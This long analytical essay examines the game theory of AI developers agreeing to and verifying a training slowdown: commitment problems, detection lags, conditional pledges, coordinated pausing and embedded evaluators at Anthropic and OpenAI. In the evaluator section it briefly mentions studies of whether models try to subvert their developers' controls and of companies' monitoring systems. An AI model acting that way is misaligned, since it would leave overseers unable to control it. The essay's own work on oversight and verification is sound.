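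Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem too. In the example, the two developers could draw lots for the whole prize, with a 60 percent chance for the leader. On average the leader would get 60 and the follower 40, against 54 and 34 from a race. But the loser of the draw would have to stay out of the race for good, despite a strong incentive to rejoin it. Unlike states, companies can own shares in each other, so a follower could collect part of the prize through a stake in the leader, though competition law limits such holdings between rivals.

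### When a pause changes who is ahead

The commitment problem is easiest to see if the follower gains ground during the pause. If it catches up, a later race would split the prize 50/50. Its reservation payoff would then rise from 34 to 44, and it would insist on at least 44 whatever it promised earlier. The leader could still get up to 56, more than the 54 it expects from racing now, so it agrees to the pause.

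If a slowdown would let the follower overtake the leader and cut the leader's share to 45, the leader refuses it. Once ahead, the follower could insist on 49, which would leave the leader no more than 51. The follower would willingly promise in advance to accept 46, but the leader has no reason to believe the promise, so they race and lose 12 between them.

| Leader's share in a race after the pause | Least the follower will then accept | Most the leader can get | Leader's choice now |
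|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 34 | 66 | Pause |
| 50 | 44 | 56 | Pause |
| 48 | 46 | 54 | Indifferent |
| 45 | 49 | 51 | Race |

Powell states the general condition. Leaving out his discount for payoffs that arrive later, bargaining fails when

F′ − F > B − (F + L)

F and L are what the follower and the leader could each secure by racing now, F′ is what the follower could secure after the pause, and B is everything they have to divide. The two cannot settle if the shift in power, F′ − F, exceeds the total cost of the conflict, B − (F + L), which is 12 here. A shift of 10 would allow a deal, but a shift of 15 would not.

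Powell finds the same condition behind preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks before its rival grows stronger, and behind surprise attacks, in which striking first gives an advantage. He also finds it in disputes over territory like the Golan Heights, which strengthens its holder in later disputes. The last case is closest to an AI pause, because a leader that slows down strengthens the rival it will have to bargain with later.

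The condition explains why the length of a pause is hard to settle. If each month of pause moved 3 points from the leader to the follower, the leader would accept four months and refuse five. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China follows the same logic, since it lets the follower draw level but not pass. Greater danger makes longer pauses possible. If each side expected to lose 10 points from racing instead of 6, their combined loss would be 20, and the leader would accept the five-month pause, which shifts 15 points. Only the combined loss matters, so the follower's fear of racing extends the acceptable pause as much as the leader's does.

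This version leaves out what the developers earn during the pause. In Powell's full model, the parties divide income period by period, and the side that is growing stronger can hand over all the current income to keep its rival from attacking. Suppose the two developers together earn 4 more during a pause than while racing, because they spend less on training, and the follower lets the leader keep the extra 4. The leader then gets 55 instead of 51 and accepts even the 15-point shift. But a pause can also delay revenue. A leader that lost more than 2 this way would refuse a pause that only let the follower draw level, unless the follower made up the difference.

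### What hidden models do to the bargaining

So far both developers have known each other's strength. Suppose instead that the leader can't tell whether the follower has a strong unreleased model. The follower would get 34 from a race without one, but with one the race would be even and each side would get 44.

The leader makes a single offer. If it offers 44, the follower accepts whether or not it has a hidden model, and the leader keeps 56. If it offers 34, a follower without the model accepts and the leader keeps 66, but a follower with the model refuses, and the leader gets only 44 from the race. The low offer gives the leader more on average if it puts the probability of a hidden model below 10/22, or about 45 percent. At 30 percent, the low offer gives the leader an average of 59.4, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30 percent risk of a race that neither side wanted.

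The follower can't prevent this by announcing its model, because a follower without one would make the same announcement to gain 10. An outside evaluator that both sides trusted could prevent it. The leader would then make the right offer every time, get 63 on average, and never end up in a race.

Real developers keep a lot from one another. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its general releases would have underestimated it during those months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced almost twice as fast over the past year, mostly because it uses its own AI in research. Diario TI notes that Anthropic, for commercial reasons, withheld much of the evidence.

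The same secrecy makes Anthropic's six-week delay a weaker signal to rivals. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. It still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

OpenAI has gone further in disclosing private information. On November 22 its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, from GPT-3.5 onward. The record included an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes his admission that publishing the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

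More information can prevent a deal. Powell points to the late 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Evaluators might likewise reveal that a follower is improving so fast that it would get well ahead of the leader during a pause. The leader would then refuse terms it might have accepted without knowing this.

A developer bargaining over its share has an incentive to overstate its strength, but once a capability limit exists, it has an incentive to understate what its models can do so that it can keep training them. Rivals should therefore be most suspicious of impressive claims before an agreement and of modest ones after it.

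### Why round numbers help

Even with full information, the two developers in the example have to agree on one division from a range, and each will hold out for the end that favors it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that people settle such choices by picking a focal point, an option that stands out, so that each side expects the other to expect it. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

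Focal points also work in open bargaining. A party that concedes past a round number has no obvious next place to stop, so both sides tend to hold there. Schelling's example was poison gas, where "no gas" is a clear rule but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and when.

By this reasoning, a complete halt to training is easier to define than a slower pace, although developers would give up much more by accepting it. Pacing is a matter of degree, so its supporters need a number. The 2023 open letter specified six months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a range, which leaves the exact length open to negotiation. A capability threshold can also be a focal point if developers associate it with a visible event, such as the first model that can do a certain kind of work without help.

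### Three units for a limit

Amodei and OpenAI have proposed waiting periods and capability thresholds. The other obvious way to set terms is by compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

Rivals negotiating a waiting period would need to agree on when it starts and which research counts as safety work, as well as how long it lasts. Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when it finishes training a model that raises the frontier. During the wait, the company may still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe to use internally, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore decides for itself when the wait starts and which research counts as safety work.

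How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how often it makes such models and how much it relies on them. A developer that finished a much more capable model every six months would have to keep its newest model out of capability research for a third to a half of the time under a 60- to 90-day rule, and about 8 percent of the time under Anthropic's. A rule that covers only models that raise the frontier would restrict the leader but not a follower whose new models match existing ones. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic would give up a lot under Anthropic's rule, which makes its support more believable.

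A compute limit is easier to define, but a fixed limit permits more capability over time as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, defended compute thresholds as a way to pick out the models that regulators should test, but called it foolish to base deployment decisions on compute alone. Anthropic used compute in a similar way in June 2026, when it proposed a framework covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds determine which developers must follow the rules and do not limit their progress. The company wanted to replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds eventually because it expected the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall,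 according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Capability thresholds come closest to what worries people, but developers have to agree on how to measure capability. Ordinary tests stop distinguishing between models once they reach top marks, so Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which has no similar limit in sight. OpenAI reports it on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. On a set of the company's own code that was held out of training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

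Pachocki has conceded that the scores are hard to compare across companies, and Mint's *Explained* gives his reasons. Developers use different test data and training mixtures, and they split text differently into tokens, the units a model predicts. Suppose one company divides a file of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while another divides it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. Both models predict the file equally well, since 250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0 are both 200, but the second score looks worse.

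Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested doing so. Microsoft also showed that a direct comparison is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokens. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Rivals would have to agree on new test data that none of them had trained on.

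A deeper problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable but leaves its score unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's score, the agreement would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. A perplexity limit would also favor developers that are better at later training than at pretraining, so even an accurate measure could leave rivals arguing about who gives up more.

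| Unit | Figure proposed so far | Main difficulty | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days; Anthropic is trying 14 | Companies must agree when the clock starts and what is exempt | The leader, if only models that raise the frontier must wait |
| Capability threshold | None | Companies lack a common measure | The leader, which reaches it first |
| Compute limit | None; 10²⁵ operations only defines who is covered | Efficient training gets around it | The developer that relies most on scale |

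A follower would seem to gain from the first two units, yet Chinese state media see American pacing as a way to lock in the American lead. These views can both be right because Amodei wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a limit on the leader lets a follower catch up only if the follower can still get the chips it needs.

### Signs that the bargaining is serious

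Endorsements cost little, so a forecaster should look for the details that parties need only if they expect to reach a deal.

Shared definitions would be the easiest sign of progress to spot. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure of capability, Diario TI reports, though he has not published Anthropic's scores. A score from Anthropic, Google or Meta on common test data would mean more than one from Microsoft, because a slowdown can't work without those three companies. Anthropic's silence is hard to interpret before December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends and it can speak more freely. OpenAI's plan also lacks basic terms. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the safety milestone for going past the limit, how to measure it or who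 would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A proposal that filled these gaps with numbers would be a clear advance, and a rival's counterproposal that also used perplexity would be a bigger one.

Each developer's decision to accept a slowdown depends on who else is bound by it. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the aims of the White House Accord, whose company signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories could serve as a list of participants, but signing the accord did not commit them to discuss limits. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports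 that in June Anthropic promised work on a credible slowdown, including meetings with governments, researchers and rival companies. A forecaster would learn more from which rivals attend such meetings, and how senior their representatives are, than from another supportive post.

Talk of compensation or exemptions would be the strongest sign, because it concerns who would lose more. In the example where the follower overtakes, the leader needs only 3 more to accept the pause, which the follower could provide through a payment, shares or an exemption for some of the leader's work. As of December 3, no leader had publicly offered a rival anything like this. Amodei's proposed law exempts smaller companies and safety research, but those exemptions would not compensate a leading developer for its losses. A developer that asks for an exemption probably expects the rule to bind it. It may also be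 trying to make the rule ineffective, so it matters whether it accepts a numerical limit on the work that remains covered.

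## Whether a promise to slow down can be trusted

If a slowdown were a prisoner's dilemma played only once, every developer would break its promise. But rival AI companies face the same choice month after month, and if one cheats now, the others may stop holding back later. That prospect can lead even a selfish company to keep its promise, provided its rivals would find out soon enough.

### How quickly rivals must catch a cheat

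Suppose a developer earns S a month while everyone holds back, D a month while it races in secret and the others hold back, and R a month when everyone races. The others hold back until they discover a breach and then race for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. They discover a breach k months after it begins, where k is the detection lag. The developer values income received a month later at δ times the same income received now, where the discount factor δ is less than 1.

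Keeping the promise is worth S/(1 − δ). Cheating earns D for k months and R from then on, which is worth (D(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ)/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (D − S) / (D − R)

Ordinary impatience puts δ slightly below 1. The chance that some developer wins the race decisively can push it much lower, because a company that expects the race to end next year has little reason to fear punishment the year after.

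Suppose a developer's monthly payoff is 12 if it cheats undetected, 10 if everyone slows down and 5 if everyone races. It will keep its promise only if δᵏ is at least 2/7, where δ is its monthly discount factor and k is the number of months rivals take to catch a cheat. If the developer's monthly patience is 0.99 and it sees a 5 percent chance each month of a decisive win, δ is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94, and rivals must catch a cheat within about 20 months. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, δ falls to 0.79 and they have about 5 months.

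These figures assume that a cheating developer is no more likely than the others to win. If each month of secret racing instead adds one percentage point to its chance of winning a prize worth 300, the expected gain from cheating rises by 3 a month, so D rises to 15 and the time allowed falls by about half.

| Monthly chance of a decisive win | Months until a win is as likely as not | Longest lag if D = 12 | Longest lag if D = 15 |
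|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 62 months | 34 months |
| 5% | 14 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 10% | 7 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 3 | 5 months | 2 months |

The sooner developers expect decisive AI, the faster monitors must detect cheating. An agreement that holds while developers think such AI is years away can collapse when they decide it is months away, even if the monitoring is no worse. A forecaster therefore needs to know when the companies' leaders expect decisive AI, and should treat news that shortens their estimates as bad for an agreement's survival, even if it makes them more willing to sign one.

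Such news arrived in November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If a developer took that to mean an even chance of a decisive win within 12 months, the longest lag it could tolerate would be 18 months with D at 12, 10 months at 15, and 2 months at 40. People who think breaking out of an agreement would give an enormous advantage have something like the last case in mind.

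The lag also has to cover the time rivals need to respond, because a company that learns of a breach cannot punish it until its own training is back at full speed. If that takes three months, a five-month limit on the lag leaves two months for detection. Outside checks have taken longer than that so far. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published on November 5, so its finding about the pace of development reached rivals about 12 weeks after the work began.

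A promise to pause is harder to trust if everyone knows when the pause will end, because nobody can punish a breach discovered after that date. Each developer then expects the others to cheat near the end, which gives it a reason to cheat earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat until they all have a reason to cheat from the first day. A fixed term such as six months is easier to agree on than an open-ended one but harder to keep, unless the developers expect to renew it.

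### Promises with conditions attached

The leading companies have made several promises that are conditional on what their rivals do. How far each can be trusted depends on who decides whether the condition holds and what the company loses by breaking its word.

The oldest such promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would judge both the rival's odds of success and the rival's values, and it has a commercial reason to judge the values inadequate. The charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise and leaves the details to agreements negotiated case by case. A rival could hardly rely on such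 a promise when deciding whether to slow down.

Several safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out the safeguards they will apply to dangerous models, allow a company to loosen its commitments if its rivals are less careful. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

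Something like these clauses is necessary in a repeated game, even though critics read them as loopholes, because the threat to stop holding back is what makes rivals keep their promises. But the clauses make a poor threat, because a company that drops its safeguards endangers itself as well as the rival it means to punish. The company also judges for itself whether rivals have fallen short, and it saves money if it decides that they have.

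Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is rational for a company that would lose ground by slowing alone. But the promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when a pause would matter most, and Amodei himself says the race is usually close. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, which it cannot measure accurately while its rivals keep unreleased models secret.

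Outsiders have already disagreed with Anthropic about another condition in its policy, which concerns whether AI is speeding up the company's research enough to create new risks. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' later report. Even people who have seen the internal evidence can thus disagree about whether a condition has been met, and Anthropic still makes the final decision.

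Breaking a promise can now bring some legal penalty. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little money for these companies, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law therefore punishes a company more for secretly breaking its promise than for openly withdrawing it. This still helps rivals, because they learn of an open withdrawal as soon as the company announces it.

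In mid-2026 Anthropic made a slowdown pledge that, according to Tech Trenches, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse. That objection is strong when the condition covers every rival, but weaker when it covers only the few that could overtake Anthropic. Even then, if Anthropic and OpenAI each promise to slow down when the other does, both could keep racing forever without breaking their promises. To start a slowdown, they also need a common starting date and someone to confirm that both have started.

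### The coordinated pausing scheme

An early design for such a mechanism, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023), proposes tying a joint pause to test results. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers receive a warning and do the same. The developer then investigates the model and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the results reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett would set higher than the threshold for pausing.

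They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who checks | What a breach costs | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Public criticism | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Whatever the audit contract provides | The auditor |
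| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to arrange but the weakest, since a single developer that ignores public pressure might cause severe harm. A pausing agreement binds its members, but a company could still decide to race and pay the fine. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign such an agreement, and some scholars thought it might break competition law. A legal requirement to pause needs a legislature to act.

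One proposal favors a mutual auditor, which every developer hires under similar contracts. Each contract lets the auditor warn the other developers when the client's model fails a test, and requires the client to pause when another company's model fails. The auditor applies the same tests to everyone, and the developers never have to agree on anything with one another, which may ease the problem with competition law. But a pause could cost a company billions of dollars, and companies may not trust one outsider with that decision. If each developer hires its own auditor instead, the tests diverge, and a company that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

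Alaga and Schuett left the most difficult parts of their scheme open. They set no danger threshold and did not define which models count as similar, so two developers could sign the same contract and expect different pauses. The scheme shortens the detection lag for dangerous models, because a warning reaches rivals at once, but it does less to reveal a developer that keeps training a model it never shows the auditor.

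In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only one organization, ARC Evals, could serve as a mutual auditor. ARC Evals is now METR, and it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It still lacks the powers they had in mind, and neither company has described any right for METR to order a pause or to alert one client to what it finds at the other. The two companies share an auditor that must not pass information between them. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that an information barrier separates METR's team at Anthropic from its METR colleagues, and that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals.

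### What evaluators inside the companies can see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state and can impose consequences, whereas the AI evaluators are there at the developers' invitation.

They have nonetheless gained a lot of access in a short time. METR once had only informal pilots with the companies and no formal commitments on access, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Most outside testing happened just before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Testing just before release is also too late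 to check compliance with a slowdown, since a developer could keep every promise about releases while its unreleased models helped to build their successors.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only developers with embedded evaluators, although the White House Accord also commits Google, Meta and xAI to outside assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, to which METR can object publicly. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter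 of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's program is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes the agreements with four organizations that OpenAI announced on November 16. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will probably test the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot limited to alignment tests that OpenAI runs after pretraining.

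Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

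None of the four assignments concerns the pace of development, which is a larger gap for a slowdown agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. Under those terms, an evaluator could assess very well whether a model is deceptive and never learn that the company had started another training run.

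In a separate review that began before the embedded program, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup risks showing others how to go faster.

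His argument shows why verification is difficult. The facts that would prove to a rival that a developer is holding back, such as its training methods and the scores of its hidden models, would also help the rival most. An evaluator can get around this by giving rivals a verdict without the evidence, and METR was free to publish its general conclusions. Rivals then have to trust the evaluator's judgment. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest verdict may be uncertain. Under a grim trigger, one mistaken verdict would permanently end an agreement that everyone was keeping. Rivals would do better to answer a suspected breach with a short, limited resumption of training than with a permanent race.

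Evaluators also miss three things that matter to a rival:

- *The training calendar.* Outsiders cannot audit when a training run starts, which was Tech Trenches' objection to Anthropic's six-week delay. Nor has Anthropic described any outside check on its 14-day wait.
- *Private compute.* A team in a developer's offices sees the computing clusters that the developer shows it. It would need contracts, bills and usage records to rule out a run on chips that the company had rented elsewhere.
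- *Rivals abroad.* No Chinese developer is part of these programs.

Employees may partly fill the first two gaps. A large training run involves many people, and some of those who signed the July statement on pacing might report a secret run. This works only if employees can speak to evaluators privately. METR asked for private staff interviews in its October proposal to developers, whereas Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list.

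Financial ties can also make an evaluator's verdict less credible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have good reason to trust a clean report from Accenture less than one from METR.

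### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most evidence about developers' intentions comes from the developers themselves. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice, so a company might make it whether or not the company was sincere. A costly signal is an act that reveals a company's intentions because it requires a sacrifice that a company without those intentions would be unwilling to make.

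A large sacrifice is not enough to make a promise to slow down credible. Suppose a sincere developer gets 10 when all slow, 8 when it races alone and 5 when all race. If its rivals believe its promise and slow down, it slows too and gains 5. A secret racer that gets 12 from racing alone, and also 5 when all race, gains 7 by persuading its rivals to slow. The racer will therefore give up more than the sincere developer to seem trustworthy, so rivals can't tell them apart by a sacrifice that is equally large for both. A signal works only if the sincere developer loses less than 5 by sending it and the racer loses more than 7.

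Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This shows that Anthropic takes evaluation seriously, but not that it would keep a promise to slow down, because the investment would cost a company planning to race the same amount. Letting evaluators inspect every training run is better evidence, because a company planning to cheat would lose the secrecy its plan depends on, while an honest company would lose only some confidentiality.

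A forecaster can apply four tests to anything a developer does in the name of a slowdown:

1. It would cost a company that intended to cheat more than one that did not.
2. Outsiders can confirm the cost without taking the company's word for it.
3. The company cannot quickly reverse it.
4. The company had no other good reason to do it.

The September endorsements of Amodei's essay fail all four. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' statement, and that support fails all four too. The employees risked more than the companies did, though signing alongside a thousand others is fairly safe. Such statements can still help in an assurance game, but not if some of the speakers would rather race while the rest hold back.

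Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos is more convincing. Amodei said that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches, and a company bent on racing would value that lead more than a cautious one would. But the estimate is his own, and the danger of misuse was a separate reason to wait. The evidence for the six-week delay also comes largely from the company itself. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity record passes the tests of visibility and permanence, since rivals can read it and OpenAI can't take the information back. It is less convincing as a sign of restraint, because it also advertised an unreleased model.

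Acts that make a company look worse are especially useful evidence of its intentions. Anthropic invited criticism when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, an admission that a company seeking only a good reputation would have avoided. The change is therefore a believable sign that in February Anthropic did not expect to pause alone in a close race. Its later moves should be weighed against this evidence.

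Embedded evaluators are the most promising signal, but the present arrangements only partly satisfy the tests. The companies admitted them voluntarily and can limit their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. They would be a much stronger signal if they had access to training schedules and computing records, permission to tell named rivals whether a developer is within an agreed limit, and a contract that made it expensive to remove them. A developer that accepted all of these conditions first would give up its ability to cheat before knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

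## Financial signals: revenue, spending commitments and share prices

A developer's willingness to accept a slowdown and keep to it depends partly on whether it can afford the cost of delay, the term C in the condition for accepting an agreement. A delay postpones revenue while the bills continue, and it may make investors less willing to fund later models. Anthropic's C became easier to estimate in the autumn of 2026, when the company had to publish its revenue, contracts and business risks before selling shares to the public.

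### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a delay holds a developer's monthly revenue flat for one month, after which growth resumes as before. From then on, the developer earns each month what it would otherwise have earned a month earlier. Over a year it loses Q₁₂ − Q₀, the amount by which its monthly revenue would have risen that year without the delay. A delay therefore costs a fast-growing company a lot, but costs even a large company almost nothing if its sales are flat.

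Only part of the growth depends on the next model, and some of the chips a developer has rented may stand idle while it waits. A month's delay then costs roughly

C = s(Q₁₂ − Q₀) + uK

where s is the share of growth that the next model would bring, K is the monthly computing bill, and u is the share of that bill that pays for idle chips. Lost revenue counts in full because the developer owes most of the bill whether or not customers appear.

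The figures for Anthropic come from its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, and from outside estimates. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, cites the brokerage GF Securities, which put Anthropic's run rate (current revenue scaled to a full year) at about $81 billion at the end of October and $89 billion in December. According to the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered them all.

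| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue now (Q₀) | $7.4 billion | Outside estimate, unaudited |
| Growth | 5% a month | Calculated from the same estimates |
| Computing bill (K), SpaceX only | $3.1 billion a month | Company's figure, expected from December |
| Growth that needs the next model (s) | One half | Assumption |
| Chips left idle (u) | One quarter | Assumption |

Monthly revenue would rise by $5.9 billion over the year, from $7.4 billion to $13.3 billion. Half of that increase is about $3 billion, and the idle chips add $0.8 billion, so a one-month delay costs about $3.7 billion and a six-week delay about $5.4 billion.

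The result depends most on growth. Anthropic's unaudited revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and at that rate a month's delay would cost more than $14 billion. The share s is also uncertain. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of last quarter's revenue. That suggests a high s, but many of those customers would have kept paying for an older model if Anthropic had released nothing new.

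The idle chips could even save Anthropic money. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power bought at short notice, a sign that it was short of chips. If chips freed from training replaced half of those purchases, Anthropic would save about $0.8 billion a month, and the cost of the delay would fall to about $2.1 billion.

All these figures assume that no customers leave, which is plausible only if rivals slow down too. Anthropic would earn about $124 billion that year on this path, so losing 1 percent of its business to rivals would cost another $1.2 billion, and losing 3 percent would double the cost of the month's delay. The company's market value was about $1,420 billion at the end of November. If a joint slowdown cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, it would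 preserve about $43 billion of that value, more than eleven times the cost of a month's delay. But a 3 percent fall in the profits investors expect Anthropic to earn would cancel the whole benefit. A company like Anthropic would therefore lose little revenue if everybody waited, but it could lose much more to a rival that didn't.

### Who depends on investors

Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company says it earns substantially all of its revenue from AI, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to fall back on.

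Estimates of what Anthropic owes for computing range from $417 billion to about $800 billion. Mowshowitz reaches the higher figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* count of about $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. Yeni Şafak notes that the lower total could nearly double if it included planned and cancellable contracts, which probably explains most of the gap. The lower figure is more useful to a forecaster because a company that slows down can drop cancellable contracts.

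| Company | What pays for its AI work | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI sales and investors | $33.2 billion in revenue, January to September (unaudited); $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30; $93.5 billion from its share offering |
| OpenAI | AI sales and investors | $122 billion raised in March; a private company, so no public accounts |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Plan in June to raise $80 billion for AI |
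| Meta | Advertising | Seeking funds for data centers in October |
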